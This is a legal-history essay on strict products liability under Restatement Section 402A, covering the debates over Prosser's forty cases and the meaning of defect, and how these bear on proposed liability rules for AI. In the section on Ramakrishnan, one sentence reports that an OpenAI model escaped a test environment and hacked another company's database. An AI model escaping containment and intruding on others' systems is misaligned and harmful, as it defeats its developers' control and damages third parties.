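The ALI publishes official comments with each section, and Prosser wrote most of those on 402A. Comment c justifies strict liability on these grounds. By marketing a product, the seller takes on a special responsibility toward any member of the public whom the product may injure. People who need a product and have to rely on its seller are entitled to expect that reputable sellers will stand behind their goods. The burden of accidental injuries should fall on sellers, as a cost of production that they can insure against. Consumers are entitled to the maximum protection, and sellers are the proper people to provide it.

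In *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, Hylton (2013) identifies deterrence, reliance, insurance and administrative costs as the most influential of Traynor's arguments in *Escola*. Two of these, reliance and insurance, are plainly in comment c. The comment's first two reasons correspond to Traynor's point that manufacturers had used advertising and trademarks to win the public's trust. The third combines his risk-spreading argument with cost internalization. The fourth could be a version of his safety argument, but the comment contains no claim that strict liability would make products safer. It also omits the expense of successive lawsuits and the difficulty of proving negligence, which had been so important in *Escola*.

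These omissions leave comment c more open than *Escola* to Priest's later objection that the theory has no limit. Without Traynor's safety argument, the defect requirement rests mostly on the section's wording, and the accompanying reasons do little to support it.

### The forty cases

In an appendix to the final draft, Prosser listed forty cases to show that courts were moving rapidly toward strict liability. According to Pushaw, nobody questioned the list until George Priest checked it two decades later. Priest found that only three of the forty clearly supported strict products liability (*Henningsen*, *Greenman* and a New York decision of 1963) and that five others possibly did. In the remaining thirty-two, the courts had relaxed the privity requirement but still based recovery on negligence or breach of an implied warranty. Priest concluded that Prosser had greatly exaggerated the trend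 and that the ALI had accepted his claim uncritically.

The check is damaging to Prosser, but I would not read the thirty-two as thirty-two cases against him.

Negligence decisions were not evidence of a move to strict liability. But a manufacturer held liable on an implied warranty, as Chrysler was in *Henningsen*, pays without proof of carelessness. Priest counted *Henningsen* among the three clear cases even though it rested on warranty. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, describes Section 402A as a way to bring the strict liability of warranty law into tort without the contractual obstacles. On that view, the warranty decisions were reasonable evidence of a trend, but not evidence that courts had adopted the rule Prosser drafted.

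According to Pushaw, Hylton replies that the ALI may have acted deliberately to speed up a change already under way in the law. If so, the ALI was not misled, but Prosser's list is no more accurate. There was some basis for such a role. Cantú notes that the committee that organized the ALI in 1923 wanted, among other things, changes that would better fit the law "to the needs of life." Critics argued that a Restatement should state the law as most courts would decide it. Some also objected that the Uniform Commercial Code, which state legislatures were then enacting, already dealt with warranties. Priest found no serious opposition to the section at the time, and the critics Cantú cites published in 1965 or later, after the ALI had voted.

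Drake (2010), in *The Tort Revolution*, argues that academics and judges made this change from the top, without an organized campaign by litigants. The ties between Traynor and Prosser support this argument. In *Greenman*, Traynor cited Prosser's article, and in *Vandermark* he cited Prosser's Restatement draft. Traynor was an adviser on the Restatement at the time, and Prosser listed *Greenman* as authority for the final version. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general movement in the courts than the citations suggest. *Henningsen* is better evidence, because the New Jersey court reached its decision independently of Prosser.

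## What courts and writers on AI have made of the rule since 1965

Strict liability for defective products spread quickly for a rule that each state's courts had to accept separately. According to Pushaw, fourteen states had adopted it within three years of the ALI's vote, and forty-one within ten.

### Why the rule spread so quickly

Priest credits the scholars. By the late 1950s, most academics who wrote about accident law accepted enterprise liability, and in 1964 the ALI, a conservative body, gave judges a text they could cite. Gary Schwartz, a torts scholar who debated Priest for years, saw a slower process in which courts loosened the negligence rules case by case over decades. He also thought the New Deal, postwar distrust of big business and the liberalism of the 1960s made judges and juries more sympathetic to injured consumers.

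Pushaw objects that slow trends cannot explain a sudden change, because they could just as easily have led courts to adopt strict liability in 1938 or 1952. This seems to overlook that pressure can build for years and take effect only when courts have a specific rule to adopt. Before 1964, a judge who favored strict liability had to piece the rule together from separate cases on products such as sausages and steering wheels, but after that the judge could simply cite Section 402A.

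Kyle Graham, another legal historian, focuses on the lawyers who brought the cases. A growing number of injury lawyers had organized after the war, and their associations circulated information about product suits, which paid better than most other injury work. Graham also points out that *Escola* was only the most famous of a huge number of cases from the 1940s to the 1960s about bottles that exploded, shattered or chipped. In these cases, courts repeatedly saw how hard it was to establish negligence from a broken bottle. Pushaw replies that the lawyers borrowed their arguments from the academics, which is probably true but does not conflict with Graham's account. Graham also found that five states never adopted the tort rule and widened warranty law instead. This is harder to reconcile with Priest's account, because it means the scholars' preferred route was not the only one available.

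### What the drafters meant by a defect

Section 402A's drafters did not define "defective," so the states that adopted the section soon had to decide whether it covered unsafe designs and poor warnings. Priest argued in 1989 that the drafters had meant only manufacturing defects, in which a product departs from its maker's own design, and had expected negligence to govern claims about designs and warnings. If Priest was right, the courts that applied strict liability to designs from the late 1960s, and to warnings in the 1970s, went well beyond the rule they had adopted.

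Both sides rely on the official comments. Comment g describes a defective condition as one that the consumer does not contemplate and that is unreasonably dangerous to him. Comment h lists sources of defects, including foreign objects, decay and poor packing, which all sound like manufacturing defects. Under comment i, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under comment n, the seller has no defense when the user merely failed to discover the defect, but has one when the user knew of the danger and unreasonably went ahead. Priest thought this rule made most sense for manufacturing defects, which users can rarely detect.

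Comments j and k are harder to reconcile with Priest's view. Under comment j, a seller may have to give directions or a warning to keep a product from being unreasonably dangerous. Comment k covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as drugs with side effects that nobody can remove. Green argues that neither comment would have been necessary if the section covered only manufacturing defects, because the danger in such a drug is present in every dose. Priest answers that all the examples in comment j involve unavoidably unsafe products, so its duty to warn was narrow.

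Priest also counted the examples in the comments. Pushaw reports that 51 of the 54 dealt with manufacturing defects. But Green, describing the same count, gives 37 manufacturing defects (about two-thirds), 11 unavoidably unsafe products and 6 defects of uncertain origin. Green also doubts that the count proves much, since several examples involve products with nothing wrong with them, such as candy that a child eats too much of.

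In Green's view, the drafters asked whether a product's performance revealed a defect, not what type of defect it was. If a gun goes off in its owner's hand when nobody has touched the trigger, it is defective, whether the fault lies in the design or the assembly. Green finds support in a 1961 ALI debate, in which Prosser explained why the draft contained the word "defective" as well as "unreasonably dangerous." The ALI's council had worried about whiskey and cigarettes, which are dangerous even when nothing is wrong with them. Prosser said he had been "rather indifferent" to the addition. If he had wanted to confine the rule to manufacturing defects, he would probably have cared about adding a word that could do so.

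*Greenman* is a useful test of the two readings because Prosser relied on it. Pushaw, following Priest, calls it a manufacturing-defect case, but the opinion does not support that description. Traynor referred to a defect "in design and manufacture," as Green points out, and Greenman's experts had testified that there were better ways to fasten the parts of the Shopsmith together. That criticism applies to every Shopsmith, not just the one Greenman's wife bought. The inadequate screws could have been a design defect or a manufacturing defect, and Traynor did not ask which.

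Pushaw concedes that nobody can settle what the drafters intended, and thinks they probably gave little thought to types of defect. This is very close to Green's position. Priest can then make only the weaker claim that the drafters were thinking mainly of manufacturing defects. That claim is plausible, since most of the earlier cases concerned contaminated food. The two sides also agree that the drafters did not foresee lawsuits over how much safety a manufacturer should build into a product that works as planned.

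### Two tests for a defective design

Those lawsuits began soon after 1965, and courts developed two tests for them. Under the consumer expectations test, taken from comment i, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits, which courts usually judge by comparing the design with a safer alternative.

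California's courts first tried to do without a test for defects. In 1972 the state's Supreme Court heard the case of a bread-truck driver who was pushed through his windshield when a faulty metal hasp gave way in a collision and the trays behind him slid forward. The court held that the jury needed to decide only whether there was a defect, with no further definition. That was enough for a broken hasp, but not for the design claim six years later in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, in which a high-lift loader tipped over on sloping ground. The injured worker argued that it should have had outriggers, a roll bar and other safety features. Almost any machine could be made a little safer at some extra cost, so the jury needed a way to decide how safe was safe enough. The court held that a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its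 benefits.

In 1994 the same court limited the first test in the case of a driver who injured her ankles when the floor of her car crumpled in a collision. Consumers have no definite expectation of how a car's floor will behave in a crash at a closing speed of 30 to 70 miles an hour, so the jury had to weigh the design's risks and benefits. Consumers' expectations would have been enough if the car had exploded at a traffic light.

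The risk-utility test also had difficulties. Its most influential version was a list of seven factors published in 1973 by John Wade, an adviser on Section 402A who later succeeded Prosser as Reporter. The list began with the product's usefulness and ended with the manufacturer's ability to spread the loss through prices or insurance. Green once criticized it with the example of an AIDS vaccine that works perfectly but gives one person in a million a rash. If another coating would prevent the rash at no extra cost, the design is defective however valuable the vaccine is, because what matters is the difference between the two designs. Green still holds this view but now believes Wade was addressing an older question, whether a product is too dangerous to sell at all.

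Comparing designs in this way brings back most of the negligence rule. In the earlier bottle example, a bottler that skips the $30,000 test is not negligent, and its design is not defective under a risk-utility test either. Traynor's argument for spreading losses therefore has little effect on design cases, unless courts count loss spreading as a factor, as Wade did. Traynor's argument about proof has more effect in California. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan quotes the state's standard jury instruction, under which the injured person must prove that the design caused the harm, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

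The 1998 products volume of the ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* replaced Section 402A with separate standards for manufacturing, design and warning defects. Liability for manufacturing defects remains strict. For design defects, the injured person must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, a test that Green calls "a negligence standard, pure and simple." Critics such as the law professors Ellen Wertheimer and Frank Vandall accused the ALI of abandoning the strict liability of 1965.

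Green disagrees, because another section of the new Restatement lets a jury infer a defect from the accident, without proof of an alternative design. Its illustrations draw on *Henningsen* and *Greenman*. He regards that section as the real successor to Section 402A, with the negligence standard applying only to disputes the original drafters had not considered. His reading of the text is fair, though it means strict liability covers a smaller share of modern cases than its name suggests. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that few courts have adopted the alternative-design requirement, but most use some form of risk-utility test for designs and a reasonableness test for warnings.

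### Whether AI is a product

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, uses this history to argue that products liability should cover AI. She quotes Traynor on mass production and says a chatbot fits the same pattern, because a company develops it out of public view and supplies the same underlying code to everyone. She would treat mass-market systems as products, while a system that a developer has adapted to one law firm's work might count as a service.

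Strict products liability does not apply to services. Traynor himself thought people who sell professional guidance should be liable only for negligence or intentional wrongs. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. One federal appeals court rejected a products claim by people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products. Courts could class a chatbot that identifies mushrooms with either the book or the charts. Sharkey wants courts to ask instead whether the reasons for strict liability apply.

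In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, and its preamble justifies liability without fault as a fair way to apportion the risks of modern technology. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

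Sharkey's analogy has merit, but it does not lead to the strict liability Traynor wanted. The bottle that injured Escola was unlike the others, but when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, every copy usually has the same tendency. The complaint is therefore about design or warnings, and most American courts would apply something close to negligence. Calling AI a product would still help injured people in states that put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

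### Proposals for strict liability

Geistfeld, who has written a history of *Escola* and is Reporter for the ALI's project on civil liability for AI, sees the opposite danger. He argued in July 2026 that the Third Restatement could impose a "perfection tax" by making AI developers liable for almost every failure of a safety measure. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate under specified physical conditions, so if it does and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. Developers typically write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash," so any crash is a departure from what the developer intended. If a defect is defined as a departure from what the maker intended, the developer would be strictly liable however good the safety measure was.

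Geistfeld's solution builds on Green's reading of Section 402A. Courts would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expected, and consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect perfection. This gives the argument over the drafters' intentions a practical use, but a court could instead treat the software the developer chose to release, rather than its goal, as the intended design. Geistfeld's test also gives warnings great weight. A company could try to lower expectations with a notice, much as Chrysler tried to limit its liability with a clause on the back of an order form, but a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car will not have read the notice.

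Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), would go much further than Section 402A. For physical injuries, he proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all harm arising from the use of AI systems, with no need to prove fault. The model is workers' compensation, with fixed benefits, an administrative agency in place of juries, and no right to sue in state court for the injuries it covers. This resembles what Priest meant by absolute liability, except that Logue sets three conditions for it:

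- The business must be the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply and will respond to liability.
- Consumers must be unlikely to respond to the risk themselves, because they misjudge it and because their own insurers do not charge them more for using risky products.
- The remaining risk must be insurable, which requires that losses strike people independently rather than all at once.

Logue thinks physical injuries meet all three conditions but losses from AI financial advice fail the third. A market crash hits every investor at once, so an adviser liable for the losses would be insuring a risk it could neither control nor spread. He would apply ordinary tort and fiduciary duties to financial advice instead.

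The third condition improves on Traynor, who assumed that a manufacturer could always insure. But it does not separate physical from financial harm as neatly as Logue suggests. Ten exploding bottles in ten million are separate accidents. If a million cars run the same software, one faulty update could injure many people on the same day, and an insurer would face losses more like those from a market crash. By Logue's reasoning, enterprise liability suits scattered physical injuries better than mass ones.

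### The case against repeating the 1960s

In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, calls the reforms of Traynor's generation "one of the most staggering policy failures of modern American history." He blames them for lost vaccines, closed public facilities, soaring insurance costs and timid companies. He notes that today's advocates of AI liability make the same promise as the earlier reformers, that liability will push companies to compete to make products safer.

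Much of Ball's evidence concerns other areas of law. His main insurance figure, a rise of 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, is for medical malpractice, in which patients generally have to prove negligence. The daycare centers, foster care and city swimming pools he cites are not manufacturers either. The vaccine makers are a better example, but Ball does not separate the effect of strict liability from that of wider negligence rules. The only work he names in support is a book by Peter Huber, a critic of modern tort law. Ball also writes that a consumer had to prove only that the product caused harm, omitting the requirement to prove that the product was defective.

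In February 2025 Ball added a correction, noting that the Third Restatement had moved design defects to a risk-utility standard, which is closer to negligence. Even this dates the change rather late, since California had been using a risk-utility test since 1978. The correction weakens his argument, because in design cases, the part of the law most relevant to AI, courts had already retreated from much of what he criticizes. Priest makes a more careful version of the complaint in his later work, arguing that liability raised prices and drove some products, including aircraft, off the market.

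Ramakrishnan defends negligence without relying on the claim that the reforms failed. He writes about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. His first objection to products liability is that it applies only when someone sells or distributes a product, so it would not cover a model that a thief steals from a careless developer, or one that the developer uses only internally. A case of this kind occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Negligence law covers all of these cases because it requires reasonable care whether or not there has been a sale.

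He also worries that a developer facing strict liability would pay for the harm its models cause but would not collect all the benefits they bring to other people. The developer might then withhold capabilities that do more good than harm, such as tools for defending computer systems.

Ramakrishnan cites *Escola* for the difficulty of proving carelessness, and his remedy is close to Gibson's. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he would allow but not require the jury to infer negligence from that behavior alone, as in *Escola*. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan is also open to a narrow rule of strict liability for such egregious behavior, which puts him closer to Traynor than the labels "negligence" and "strict liability" suggest.

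His most distinctive argument concerns evidence. A developer that studies its model's dangers creates documents that plaintiffs can use against it, and strict liability would not remove the temptation to avoid such studies. It could even encourage riskier choices. If a developer lets anyone download a model, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show that the attacker used it, whereas a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log what users do. A reckless decision to release the model counts against the developer under negligence but not under strict liability, which still requires victims to prove which model hurt them. That problem did not arise in Escola, because the bottler was known.
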